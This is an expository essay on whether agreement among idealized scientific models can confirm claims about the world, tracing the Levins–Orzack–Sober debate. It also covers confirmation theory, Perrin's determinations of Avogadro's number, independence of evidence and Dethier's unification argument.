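# The objection that agreement among idealized models cannot confirm claims about the world

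## Idealized models and what it means for them to agree

Robustness analysis means deriving one result from several models of the same system to judge how far to trust that result. It matters most in fields such as economics, evolutionary biology and climate science, where researchers often cannot check a model's result against observation. The best-known defence of the practice is *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the biologist Richard Levins. In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models gives no reason to believe a claim about the world unless someone already knows that at least one of the models is true. Philosophers of science have debated the objection ever since.

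### Models and their false assumptions

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, often a set of equations or a computer program, which scientists study in place of the thing itself. Frigg and Hartmann (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, call what a model represents its target system, or target. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) uses the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Its target is a city with two groups of residents. Schelling placed members of two equally large groups at random on a checkerboard and gave each a preference about the make-up of its neighbourhood. Even when individuals wanted only a third of their neighbours to belong to their own group, they ended up in homogeneous clusters.

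No city is a checkerboard, and people also move for reasons of rent and work, which the model leaves out. Some of these differences are omissions. A description of the planets that gives only their positions leaves out everything else about them, but that doesn't make it false. Other differences are distortions, as when a physicist treats a planet as a perfect sphere. From here on, "idealization" means a distorting assumption, one that modellers know is false of the target but make anyway because it simplifies the work.

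Modelers have little choice but to idealize. Levins estimated that a faithful model of interacting, evolving populations would require perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime. The equations had no analytic solution, and the computers of the day could not handle them. Levins added that even a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a reader.

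It can be hard to tell how much error a false assumption introduces, but in mechanics a physicist can often work it out. Suppose a physicist assumes that a puck slides on frictionless ice, when the true coefficient of friction is 0.01. Mechanics gives a deceleration of about 0.1 metres per second squared, so a puck moving at 10 metres per second loses about one per cent of its speed in the first second. The physicist therefore knows the size of the error and can include friction when it matters. Biologists can sometimes do something similar. The founders of population genetics, Haldane, Fisher and Wright, all assumed a constant environment, though they knew this was false. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. Levins argued that the assumption was harmless for that purpose, because a selection pressure that varies between 0.001 and 0.01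 has effects somewhere between those of constant pressures at the two values.

Such calculations need a theory that covers both the factor left out and the factors kept in, and population biology had no such theory. Measuring a simple model's error would have required the full equations, which nobody could write down or solve. Biologists who worked with simple predator–prey equations hoped that their unrealistic assumptions would cancel one another, and that small departures from reality would change the conclusions only slightly. Nothing guarantees this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases, several from the physics of phase transitions, in which a system at an idealized limit behaves differently from every system short of the limit, however close.

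### Levins's proposal

Levins pointed out that everyone knows which features of a geographic map to read and which to ignore. Places that touch on the map touch in reality, but the colours are arbitrary, and a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. There is no such common knowledge about a mathematical model, so there is always room to doubt whether a result depends on the essentials of the model or on the details of its simplifications. Levins therefore proposed that biologists treat the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. He concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," because if the models lead to similar results, the result is relatively free of the details of any one of them.

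In Levins's phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," the lies are the idealizations. They are independent insofar as the models do not all contain the same ones, and the intersection is whatever follows from every model in the set. Peter Taylor, in *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, compares the phrase with old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers to look for the points on which the separately slanted accounts agree. In both cases, a particular distortion is expected to affect only the accounts that contain it. Taylor adds that Levins did not intend the method to guarantee truth.

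In his own example, Levins wanted to show that an uncertain environment leads species to evolve broad niches, where a niche is the range of conditions in which a species can thrive. Suppose a population meets two kinds of conditions, with frequencies *p* and 1 − *p*, and its fitness (its rate of multiplication) is *W*₁ in the first and *W*₂ in the second. If the two kinds form a fine patchwork in space, each individual meets both, and the population grows at the average rate *pW*₁ + (1 − *p*)*W*₂. If they alternate in time, growth multiplies across generations, and the long-run rate is *W*₁ᵖ*W*₂¹⁻ᵖ.

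If *p* is 0.7 and the population has one unit of fitness to divide between the two conditions, its best choice in the spatial patchwork is to put everything into the more common condition, which gives a rate of 0.7. When the conditions alternate over time, that choice drives the population extinct, because a single generation in the rarer condition multiplies it by zero. The best division is then 0.7 to 0.3, which gives a long-run rate of about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Specialization is therefore favoured in a stable patchwork, but a broad niche does better when conditions are uncertain over time.

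This calculation is a two-condition version of the second of Levins's three models. The full model has a continuous range of environments, each so different from the others that fitness in one is no help in another. His first model has distinct habitats that may resemble each other, and it gives every type of organism a fitness curve of the same shape. Both models leave out genetics and are used only to find which population would be best. The third has a single gene with two variants, and the rules of inheritance restrict which populations are possible. The three models make different false assumptions, but in all of them selection in an uncertain environment favours the highest product of fitnesses across conditions, and all three yield the broad niche.

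Levins also distrusted one result on which two models agreed, that a high intrinsic rate of increase, *r*, leads to a smaller average population. It follows, he reported, from the logistic equation d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*, where *x* is the size of the population and *K* the number that the environment can support. Egbert Leigh had also derived it for a system of many predators and prey without *K*. Levins traced both derivations to the fact that a high *r* in these models speeds up the crash of an overgrown population as well as the recovery of a small one. Nobody had intended that when they defined *r*, and it may or may not be true of real animals. He noted that outside predation can reverse the result. If predators remove a constant fraction *m* of the population per unit of time, the logistic population settles at *K*(1 − *m*/*r*), which rises with *r*. With *K* at 1,000 and *m*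 at 0.1, an *r* of 0.2 gives a population of 500 and an *r* of 0.5 gives 800. So even in 1966 Levins considered what agreeing models had in common, not just how many there were.

### Core, auxiliary assumptions and robust results

Later writers have named the parts of this argument. The core is the set of assumptions that all the models share and that modellers think produce the result. In Schelling's case, it is the mild preference for neighbours of one's own group and the readiness to move. Auxiliary assumptions are those that differ, or could differ, from model to model, such as the size of the board or the distance over which residents notice their neighbours. Many of them are idealizations. A result is robust if it follows from every model in such a varied set, and models agree when they share a robust result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni observe that theorists in biology and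 economics often just replace one set of unrealistic assumptions with another and derive the same or a similar result again.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, wrote the structure out in symbols. Let *C* be the core, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on the variable parts, and *R* the result. If *C* with *V*₁ implies *R*, *C* with *V*₂ implies *R*, and so on, then *C* implies *R* whenever at least one of the *V*s holds. If the list includes every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so *C* alone implies *R*. Modellers seldom have a complete list. For incomplete lists, Levins claimed only that a more inclusive list justifies more confidence that *C* implies *R*, and that a wide enough one may justify the claim that *C* usually implies *R*.

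### Two senses of confirmation

Whether agreement among models "confirms" a result depends partly on what the word means. In *Confirmation Theory*, Patrick Maher (2005) distinguishes two meanings that even eminent philosophers have confused. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability at all, and absolutely if the probability given the evidence is above some threshold of at least one half.

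Maher gives the example of a fair coin that will be tossed twice. The hypothesis that both tosses land heads has a probability of 1/4, which rises to 1/2 once the first toss lands heads. The first toss confirms the hypothesis incrementally because it raises its probability, but not absolutely, because the probability is still not above 1/2. With 1,000 tosses, a first head still doubles the probability that every toss will land heads, but that hypothesis remains almost certainly false.

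Aki Lehtinen, a recent defender of the view that agreement among models can confirm a result, claims only that it provides incremental confirmation. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* concedes that many of the criticisms would be justified against a claim of absolute confirmation. This is a large concession for anyone who has to act on a result, because a result may still be more likely false than true after its probability rises. To rely on the result, they also need to know where the probability started and how far it moved.

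### Three claims that agreement might support

Confirmation is always confirmation of something, and a set of agreeing models puts three different claims within view. In Schelling's case they are these:

- The result follows from the core: mild preferences lead to clustering, whatever the size of the board and the other details.
- The core is present in the target: the residents of some actual city have such preferences and move because of them.
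- The result holds in the target: that city is segregated, or will become so.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A city may be segregated because of its laws or rents, even though its residents have no such preference. Or the residents may have the preference and the mathematics may be sound, but a housing shortage keeps everyone in place.

The claims also call for different evidence. The first concerns what follows from what, so derivations bear on it directly and no one needs to observe a city to check it. The second calls for observation, for example of how people choose where to live. The third can draw on observation of the target itself, or on the first two claims together with a reason to think that nothing else in the target interferes. Levins reasoned in the latter way in 1993, arguing that agreement across a wide range of models supports the claim that the conclusion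 depends on the core, and that confidence that the core is true then strongly supports the conclusion. On his account, observation plays a role in choosing the core and again in testing its predictions.

The dispute is about the third claim. Even severe critics can grant that a varied set of models helps to show what a core implies, but they deny that the agreement gives any reason to believe that the result holds in the target. They have an obvious reason for suspicion, since the exercise requires no new data, as Lehtinen (2018) acknowledges in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*. Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness analysis on its own cannot establish that a result holds in the target. Its defenders now make the more limited claim that agreement can add to the support for a result when there is also empirical evidence for the assumptions behind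 it.

Someone who finds an agreement of this kind therefore has a series of questions to answer, and their order matters because an early answer can settle the case. For instance, if one of the models is known to be true, whatever follows from it is also true, and the agreement of the others is irrelevant.

1. What does anyone know about the truth of the models, taken singly or as a set?
2. Do the models agree as separate measurements of one object agree, or only as separate calculations do?
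3. What do the models share, and does it support a robust theorem, as the philosopher Michael Weisberg calls a conditional claim that leads from the core to the result?
4. Which assumptions produce the result, and which could a modeller drop or replace without losing it?
5. What else might explain the agreement, and which of these explanations do the models at hand rule out?
6. Can a derivation raise the probability of a claim about the world at all, when it brings no new observation?
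7. Which observations support the core or the result, and how does their support reach the claim in dispute?
8. If the agreement leaves that claim where it was, what can modellers still learn from it, or from the places where the models disagree?

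## What is known about the models: Orzack and Sober's argument

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), Orzack and Sober asked what a modeller must know about her models before she can learn anything about the world from their agreement. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) sets out their argument step by step.

Orzack and Sober's argument defines a robust result *R* in the strictest sense, as a logical consequence of every model in the set. A modeller who has derived such a result may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know whether any is true. Orzack and Sober held that agreement guarantees the truth of *R* only in the first case.

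### If at least one model is true

A valid derivation never leads from true assumptions to a false conclusion, so if any of the models is true, *R* is true. A modeller who knows which model is true can derive *R* from it alone and ignore the others. If she knows only that one of the models is true, she has to derive *R* from each of them, because any single model she picks may be false. She can then conclude, by what logicians call an argument by cases, that *R* holds whichever model is true.

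Suppose that a gene has two variants, *A* and *a*, and that individuals with two copies of *A* leave more offspring than individuals with two copies of *a*. A biologist wants to know whether *A* will become more common, but she does not know how many offspring individuals with one copy of each variant leave. They might leave as many as those with two copies of *A*, as few as those with two copies of *a*, or a number in between. She writes a model for each possibility, and in a large population that mates at random, *A* becomes more common in all three. If she knows that one of the three possibilities holds, she can conclude that *A* will become more common, even if she does not know which one it is.

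Her conclusion depends on the list being complete, but individuals with one copy of each variant might do better than both of the other types. If fitness is 1 with two copies of *A*, 1.05 with one copy of each and 0.9 with two copies of *a*, then *A* settles at a frequency of 0.75, and it becomes less common if it starts above that. She can't learn of this possibility from the three agreeing models, so she has to rule it out in some other way, for instance by counting offspring.

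### If every model is false

Valid reasoning from a false assumption can lead to a true conclusion or a false one. If one person believes that London is in France, another that it is in Spain and a third that it is in Italy, all three beliefs imply that London is in Europe, which is true. They also imply that it is in a country with a Mediterranean coast, which is false. The beliefs agree fully on both conclusions, so nobody could use that agreement to tell which conclusion to accept.

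The biologist's models are in the same position if she takes them literally. All three assume an infinite population, in which chance plays no part, and no real population is infinite. In a real population, a new variant that gives carriers of a single copy a one per cent advantage dies out by chance about 98 times in 100, while it is still rare. Yet all three models imply that a favoured variant spreads. The biologist can correct for this because population genetics includes a theory of chance effects, but she could not have discovered the problem by comparing the three models.

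Weisberg adds an argument that makes the objection look fatal. Someone who knows that her models are true does not need robustness analysis. Modellers use it when every model contains idealizations and they want to know which results to believe. But a model that contains an idealization is, taken as a whole, false, so the method seems to work only for people who do not need it. The argument by cases is an exception, because a modeller who uses it does need all the derivations, but it requires at least one true model, and a set of idealized models contains none.

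### If nobody knows whether a model is true

According to Levins, Orzack and Sober conclude that the agreement in this situation does not prove *R*, but according to Weisberg, they conclude that it provides no evidence about *R* at all. The difference matters because evidence can fall far short of proof, as some simple probability helps to show.

Let *D* stand for "at least one of the models is true". If *D* holds, *R* is certain, so the probability of *R* is

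P(*R*) = P(*D*) + P(*R* | not *D*) × (1 − P(*D*)).

P(*R* | not *D*) is the probability that *R* is true if all the models are false. Suppose the modeller gives *D* a probability of 0.02 and thinks that *R* has a 0.3 chance of being true if all her models are false. Then P(*R*) is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.314. Almost all of this comes from the 0.3, which she might have based on how often similar systems behave as *R* describes. Suppose she then builds a fourth idealized model, which also yields *R*, and P(*D*) rises to 0.021. If the 0.3 stays the same, P(*R*) rises to about 0.315.

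With the same 0.3, other states of knowledge give these values:

| What the modeller believes about her set | P(*D*) | P(*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| Every model is false | 0 | 0.300 |
| There is a slight chance that one is true | 0.02 | 0.314 |
| The odds that one is true are even | 0.5 | 0.650 |
| One is certainly true | 1 | 1.000 |

To raise the probability of *R* to 0.9 in this way, she would need a P(*D*) of about 0.86. If each new model added 0.001 to P(*D*), she would need more than 800 further mutually incompatible models, since overlapping models would add less.

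Even these figures are too favourable to the models. If the modeller knows that an assumption is false, a model that contains it has no chance of being true. P(*D*) is then zero and stays zero however many such models she adds. The calculation also treats the fourth derivation as new information. Before it, she gave *R* a 0.3 chance supposing the fourth model was true, and afterwards she gives it a chance of 1 on the same supposition. Had she known all along that the fourth model implies *R*, her estimate would already have reflected this, and P(*R*) would not have changed. McLoone, Orzack and Sober restated the objection along similar lines in 2025. Lehtinen reports their argument that existing accounts of confirmation by robustness treat logical truths as if they were evidence.

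"No evidence" is therefore slightly too strong for a modeller who gives her models some chance of being true and did not foresee the derivation. But the agreement provides very little evidence when P(*D*) is tiny. To get more evidence from it, she has to change one of the two numbers. She can argue, as Levins did in his reply, that *R* is likely even if all the models are false. Or she can set a standard weaker than truth, which a model is more likely to meet.

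### The charge of non-empirical confirmation

Orzack and Sober also objected to the kind of support that Levins seemed to offer. Scientists ordinarily confirm a claim by observing something that is more likely if the claim is true. In robustness analysis, they examine models and collect no data. Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was proposing a new form of confirmation without observation, and rejected it.

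Orzack and Sober based this reading on Levins's discussion of the intrinsic rate of increase, *r*. Levins had written that the result linking a high *r* to a smaller population was fragile and "cannot be asserted as a biological fact." They inferred that, for Levins, a robust result could be asserted as a fact, and hence that robustness was evidence of truth "as distinct from its observational confirmation." Levins's article contains field data on niches, from 21 collections of fruit flies in Puerto Rico. He used them to compare two ways of measuring niche breadth, not to check whether uncertain environments produce broad niches.

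The inference from the remark about *r* is weaker than it looks, because Levins may have thought that a result must be robust before a biologist asserts it without thinking that robustness is enough. He also mentioned in 1966 that quantitative results are important for testing hypotheses, so he evidently expected hypotheses to be tested.

On the other hand, Levins's 1993 reply supports Orzack and Sober's reading. In it, he restates his original claim as the view that an inference becomes more reliable when several models jointly yield it. He adds that in 1966 this seemed so obvious to him that he gave no argument for it. This view is very close to what Orzack and Sober took him to mean, and their argument puts it in doubt.

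### Levins's reply

In 1993, Levins objected mainly that Orzack and Sober had analysed a different problem from his. They sorted models into true and false ones, but he thought a useful model must both resemble its target and differ from it, so some of its parts may be true while others are false or hold only in a few cases. He saw the task as finding out what follows from the true part.

In his formal version of this, every model combines a core *C* with a variable part *V*. If the list of *V*s covers every possibility, then whenever the core is true, one of the models is true as a whole, so P(*D*) equals the probability of the core. This is a sound argument by cases. The biologist's three models of the gene have this form if her list is complete and nothing else in the models is false.

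Most variable parts, however, are idealizations, as they are in Levins's own models of the niche. Adding more false assumptions to the list cannot make it complete, because the true one is still missing. Levins therefore had to extrapolate from the false *V*s he had tried to the true one, which nobody could write down. He acknowledged something like this when he said that "*C* usually implies *R*" is unexciting as a mathematical theorem but may be good biology. The extrapolation may well be reasonable, but it depends on whether the real complications in a population behave like the ones in the models, which is a fact about the population that the derivations cannot establish.

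Levins answered the charge that he had proposed a route to truth without observation. Biologists, he said, rely on observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions. This shows that the method uses data, but not that agreement among models is evidence for *R*. Observations that support the core do so before anyone compares models. And if biologists observe that *R* holds, that observation supports *R* directly, however many models yield *R*.

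Lehtinen defends confirmation by robustness but accepts this part of Orzack and Sober's argument. The direct support an observation gives *R* depends on how probable the observation would be if *R* were true, and another derivation of *R* does not change that probability. He concludes that any empirical support from agreement among models must be indirect, through evidence for other parts of the models.

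Only a conditional claim remains of Levins's reply, that *R* is likely to be true if the core is true. Agreement among models can support this claim, but how much it supports *R* itself depends on how well observation supports the core. Suppose a set of derivations raises a modeller's probability for *R*, given the core, from 0.6 to 0.9, and that *R* has a probability of 0.3 if the core is false. If she has good evidence for the core and gives it a probability of 0.8, P(*R*) rises from 0.54 to 0.78. If she gives the core a probability of only 0.1, P(*R*) rises from 0.33 to 0.36. The same derivations raise P(*R*) eight times as much in the first case, entirely because of what she knows about the target.

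Levins changed his claim, or at least made it much more definite than in 1966. Orzack and Sober attacked the idea that agreement among models is evidence for *R*, whereas Levins defended the idea that it is evidence for a link between the core and *R*. The new claim is easier to defend, and Orzack and Sober's argument does not refute it. Weisberg nevertheless found Levins vague about how the procedure helps to confirm a model's predictions. Weisberg himself grants that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but denies that it settles the matter for sets with a common causal structure.

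Levins also distinguished several ways to use a theoretical result, which need different amounts of support. A biologist may apply the result to a particular population, claim only that it holds if nothing else interferes, or, most cautiously, claim that a process tends to move a population in a certain direction, without predicting where it ends up. For the niche, the most cautious claim is that uncertainty favours broader niches. This could be true even of a species whose niche stays narrow because a competitor keeps it out of most habitats. Agreement among models supports such a claim more strongly, because the claim depends much less on what the models omit. But nobody could infer from it that a particular species has a broad niche.

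Levins ended his reply by rejecting formal analysis as a framework for judging a research strategy. That may be fair when choosing which models to build next, but it is no defence of an inference. Someone who asserts *R* because several models yield it has given a reason, and it is legitimate to ask whether that reason is good.

### Models that are only nearly true

The other objection to the argument is that it demands too much. No model in any science is true in every detail, yet engineers and physicists rely on models every day. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012), James Justus describes the intuition behind robustness as being about models that are "idealized but credible", and says that a proper basis for the inference has been hard to find. A natural suggestion is that the models need only be approximately true. It is much easier to believe that a set contains a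 nearly true model than a completely true one.

Valid derivations preserve truth, but a conclusion validly derived from nearly true assumptions need not be nearly true. An example comes from Levins's dispute with Orzack and Sober over what makes one model more general than another. The equation d*N*/d*t* = *rN* describes a population that grows without limit. Adding a term for crowding gives d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + α*N*², where α is negative. Levins pointed out that even the smallest negative α changes the results qualitatively.

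In a population of 100 with *r* at 0.1 per year and α at −0.000001, crowding at first reduces growth by one part in a thousand, so the equation without crowding is very nearly true. After ten years, that equation gives 272 individuals and the equation with crowding gives 271. After a hundred years, they give about 2.2 million and 96,000. The population with crowding then levels off at 100,000, while the other keeps growing.

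Agreement among many nearly true models does not prevent this. In the simplest model of predators and prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently, both populations rise and fall in regular cycles for ever. This happens for any positive growth, capture and death rates, so a modeller could vary them all and obtain thousands of models that agree. But Weisberg notes that the cycles do not persist if the model is changed slightly, for example by limiting the density of the prey. If the prey's growth rate is 0.5 per year and crowding would stop their growth only at a hundred times their equilibrium number, small swings lose half their size roughly every 280 years. No one would notice this over a decade, but it makes the claim that the cycles never end false, even though all of the thousands of models imply it.

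A better suggestion is that a model should be adequate for a particular purpose. The equation without crowding is adequate for a ten-year forecast of the population above but useless for a hundred-year one. Levins mentions that bacteriologists use the same equation to tell species apart, which works because they apply it only to the phase when a colony grows this way. Let *D*\* be the claim that at least one of the models is adequate for this result, meaning that its answer to the question at hand is correct. If all the models yield *R*, the earlier formula also holds with *D*\* in place of *D*, and *D*\* may be far more probable than *D*.

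But the argument then depends on *D*\*, an empirical premise that is easy to assume without noticing. Once every model has yielded *R*, at least one of them is right about *R* if and only if *R* is true, so *D*\* and *R* are either both true or both false. A modeller who believes *D*\* because the models agree has assumed her conclusion. She needs grounds for *D*\* that she could have had before seeing the models' results about *R*, such as a record of success on similar questions.

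Suppose that one of a scientist's models has been right about 18 of 20 comparable questions. That is a good reason to trust its answer, but she would have the same reason if the other models did not exist. She needs the models' agreement when she has grounds to think that at least one of them is literally true, or adequate, but cannot say which. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examined whether climate models met conditions under which their agreement would be significant. She suggested that modellers aim for a collection that they can expect to include at least one model adequate for the hypothesis of interest. None of the arguments she considered allowed scientists to infer from agreement among the models of the time that an interesting hypothesis about future climate was likely to be true, a result she called "disappointing".

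A theory can sometimes provide the missing premise, and then even models that a biologist knows to be false can establish a result by agreeing. In Levins's example, a selection pressure varies between 0.001 and 0.01. If each copy of a variant confers an advantage *s*, and chance plays no part, the variant needs about 9.2/*s* generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. That is about 9,200 generations at 0.001 and 920 at 0.01. When the real pressure varies between these values, both constant-pressure models are false, but the real time must lie between the two figures. The variant therefore takes over within 10,000 generations, as both models imply. The biologist can draw this conclusion because she has measured the range of the pressure and can prove that no pressure within it gives a time outside the two figures. If she lacked either the measurement or the proof, the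 agreement of two false models would not justify the conclusion.

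## Agreeing measurements and agreeing derivations

A scientist who measures a quantity in several different ways and gets the same value each time has a strong reason to trust it. Each measurement could have come out differently if the target had been different, even with the assumptions behind it held fixed. For example, a thermometer that reads 4 degrees in one refrigerator would have read 8 in a warmer one. A result derived from several models does not depend on the target in this way. Levins's three models yield a broad niche whatever real fruit flies do, because that result follows mathematically from the assumptions he chose.

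### Four kinds of robustness

The philosopher James Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, distinguished four things that go by the name:

- Inferential robustness means that a conclusion survives when someone analyses the same data in different ways. An economist might estimate from one survey how much a year of schooling adds to wages, then repeat the estimate with and without adjustments for age and region.
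- Derivational robustness is agreement among results deduced or computed from different assumptions, as in Levins's models of the niche.
- Measurement robustness is agreement among different measurements of the same thing, as when a geologist dates a rock by the decay of its uranium and again by the decay of its potassium.
- Causal robustness means that a relationship persists when circumstances change, which helps to separate causes from mere correlations. Barometers fall before storms, but nobody can bring on a storm by forcing the needle down.

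Even if agreement among measurements confirms a claim, agreement among derivations may not. When a geologist measures a rock by a second method, she gets a new observation that could have contradicted the first. But if an economist runs several analyses on a survey that left out the unemployed, they all have the same gap, however closely they agree.

### Perrin's determinations of Avogadro's number

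The usual example of measurement robustness is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, *N*, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (a mole of water is about 18 grams). At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. In *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) collected thirteen determinations of *N*, some from his own laboratory and some from other physicists.

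For one of them, he suspended tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height, as air does above the ground. How quickly they thin out depends on the weight of a grain and on *N*. Perrin worked out the weight, counted the grains at different heights under a microscope, and calculated *N*.

Another method used the grains' constant jittering, known as Brownian motion. According to Einstein's theory, the mean square distance that a grain drifts along any one axis in a time *t* is *RTt*/(3π*ηaN*), where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water and *a* the radius of the grain. If *N* is 6 × 10²³, a grain with a radius of 0.212 micrometres typically drifts about 8 micrometres in 30 seconds at room temperature. If *N* were twice as large, it would drift about 5.5 micrometres.

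Physicists also obtained *N* from radioactivity. Radium gives off alpha particles, each of which becomes an atom of helium. They counted the particles and measured the volume of helium that built up, then calculated how many atoms a mole of the gas contains.

| Method | *N*, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Distribution of grains by height | 6.83 |
| Drift of grains | 6.88 |
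| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Spectrum of heat radiation | 6.4 |
| Helium from radium | 6.4 |

Perrin's thirteen values ran from about 6.0 to 7.5, and the modern value is 6.02. The methods could all have been wrong, but there was no common reason for them to be wrong by the same amount. A mistake about the grains would not affect the value from helium. Even the two methods that depend on a grain's radius would be affected differently by an error in it. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 10 per cent, his value from the heights would have been 25 per cent too low and the one from the drift only 9 per cent too low.

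A rough calculation shows how unlikely it is that methods with unrelated faults would agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a faulty method could give any value from 10²² to 10²⁵, with each power of ten equally likely. It would give a value between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³ about 3 per cent of the time. Four methods with unrelated faults would all do so about once in a million attempts.

Nothing guaranteed that the values would agree. The editors' notes in the Einstein Papers describe a discrepancy between values of *N*, including one Einstein had based on the viscosity of solutions and another on Max Planck's law of heat radiation. Einstein took the discrepancy seriously, and in 1909 he drew Perrin's attention to the viscosity method. Jacques Bancelin tested Einstein's formula in Perrin's laboratory the following year. Einstein then corrected his derivation and recalculated *N* as 6.56 × 10²³,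 while Bancelin's later work gave 7.0 × 10²³.

Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* quotes Perrin's conclusion that the existence of molecules had a probability "bordering on certainty". This is a stronger claim than that he had measured *N* accurately, and Castellani lists half a dozen rival accounts of how the agreement among measurements of *N* supports it.

### How independent tests combine

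Suppose a test comes out positive 90 per cent of the time if a claim is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A positive result is nine times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by nine. Three independent tests that all come out positive multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. If the claim had a probability of 0.1 beforehand, its odds were 1 to 9. They are now 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99.

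The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent in a particular sense, which Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call conditional probabilistic independence. For someone who already knows whether the claim is true, the result of one test must give no further information about the result of another. In symbols, with *H* for the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the results,

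P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*),

and the same equation must hold with "not *H*" in place of *H*.

Scientists usually check whether their methods use different materials, assumptions or theories, a property Stegenga and Menon call ontic independence. A shared assumption does no harm if it is as secure as the wave theory of light, but a doubtful one can produce agreement by itself. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure in bacteria with both electron and light microscopes, using several ways of fixing the cells, and named it the mesosome. Most biologists now think it was an artefact of sample preparation.

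Tests that share a weakness can still support a true conclusion. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues had six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. All six came from material they had purified in the same way, and critics pointed out that up to 5 per cent of it could have been undetected protein. Avery's group was right, but the agreement among the six tests could not rule out the possibility that protein caused the transformation.

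A shared weakness can make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the three tests above keep their individual error rates but share a part that fails 5 per cent of the time, and every test comes out positive when it fails. Two positive results then multiply the odds by about 15 instead of 81, and raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.63. A third positive result lowers it slightly, to 0.62. Working tests sometimes miss a true claim, so a long unbroken run of positives suggests that the shared part has failed.

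Stegenga and Menon also show that methods with nothing in common can fail the condition. In their example, half the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla. A hair at the scene shows that the murderer is blond, and a blood stain shows that he has type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 per cent for the other suspects. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to a third.

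They admit that the example is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common. In practice, it is hard to know whether the condition holds. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, adds that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two may agree because somebody adjusted one to match the other.

### Dethier's argument that models are no different

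Stegenga and Menon left models aside, but Dethier (2022) argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that the same reasoning applies to models. A physicist who wants to know whether an object falls at about 10 metres per second after one second can point a radar gun at it or consult a model of free fall. The gun's reading is evidence if she has good reason to think the gun works. Dethier says the same of the model report, his term for the fact that the model represents the object as moving at that speed.

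If model reports can be evidence, the rules of probability apply to them as they do to readings. For any two pieces of evidence, the number by which they jointly multiply the odds on *H* is

(*S* given *H* / *S* given not *H*) × (the factor for *E*₁) × (the factor for *E*₂).

*S* is the probability of getting both pieces of evidence divided by what it would be if they were independent. In the example of the shared part, two false positives occur together about 5.3 times as often as they would if they were independent. Dividing 81 by 5.3 gives the factor of about 15. The formula is the same whether a piece of evidence came from a laboratory or a model.

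Dethier answers three objections. One is Nancy Cartwright's 1991 argument that different models are unlike different instruments, because they are alternative descriptions of one thing and at most one of them can be correct. Woodward has argued similarly. Dethier replies that only the accuracy of the models' reports matters, and that models with incompatible assumptions can all give accurate reports. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false in detail but predicts the positions of most planets very well.

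Critics also object that a derivation brings no new data. Dethier thinks accepting this objection would leave much of science without support, since physicists rely on a model of the pendulum when they trust measurements from small swings more than those from large ones. He also points out that repeating an experiment reduces random error, while changing the equipment guards against systematic error. He argues that varying a model can also guard against systematic error, even if only experiments bring more data.

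Dethier argues that a record of accurate predictions can justify trust in a model even if nobody can remove its false assumptions. A doubtful idealization shared by all the models limits what their agreement can show, but so does a doubtful instrument shared by several experiments. He thinks philosophers have made an unfair comparison between weak cases of agreement among models and Perrin's work, the most impressive case of agreement among experiments.

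Dethier nevertheless expects agreement among models to be weaker evidence in practice than agreement among measurements. As scientists learn more about a phenomenon, they can find more ways to measure it. For example, Perrin could use the drift of a grain to measure *N* after Einstein had connected the two. More knowledge also rules out more models, so scientists tend to compare many different models when they know little and each model deserves little trust.

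### Reasons to keep them apart

Dethier reads Woodward as concerned that a new experiment always provides new empirical evidence, while a new derivation does so only sometimes, if at all. Lehtinen agrees with Dethier that robustness can confirm, but he thinks that derivations and experiments differ enough to need separate accounts. An experiment's result is itself an observation, whereas a model's result may be purely theoretical, in which case deriving it again shows only that it depends less on one of the auxiliary assumptions.

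Lehtinen also points out that an experimenter who repeats an experiment gets new data, while a modeller who repeats a derivation from the same assumptions learns only whether she made a mistake the first time. An experiment can also show the effects of causes the experimenter does not know about. When Robert Brown watched particles from pollen jitter under his microscope in 1827, he was seeing the effect of molecular collisions, although he did not know it. A derivation cannot reveal an unknown cause in this way, because the target affects it only through what the modeller puts in.

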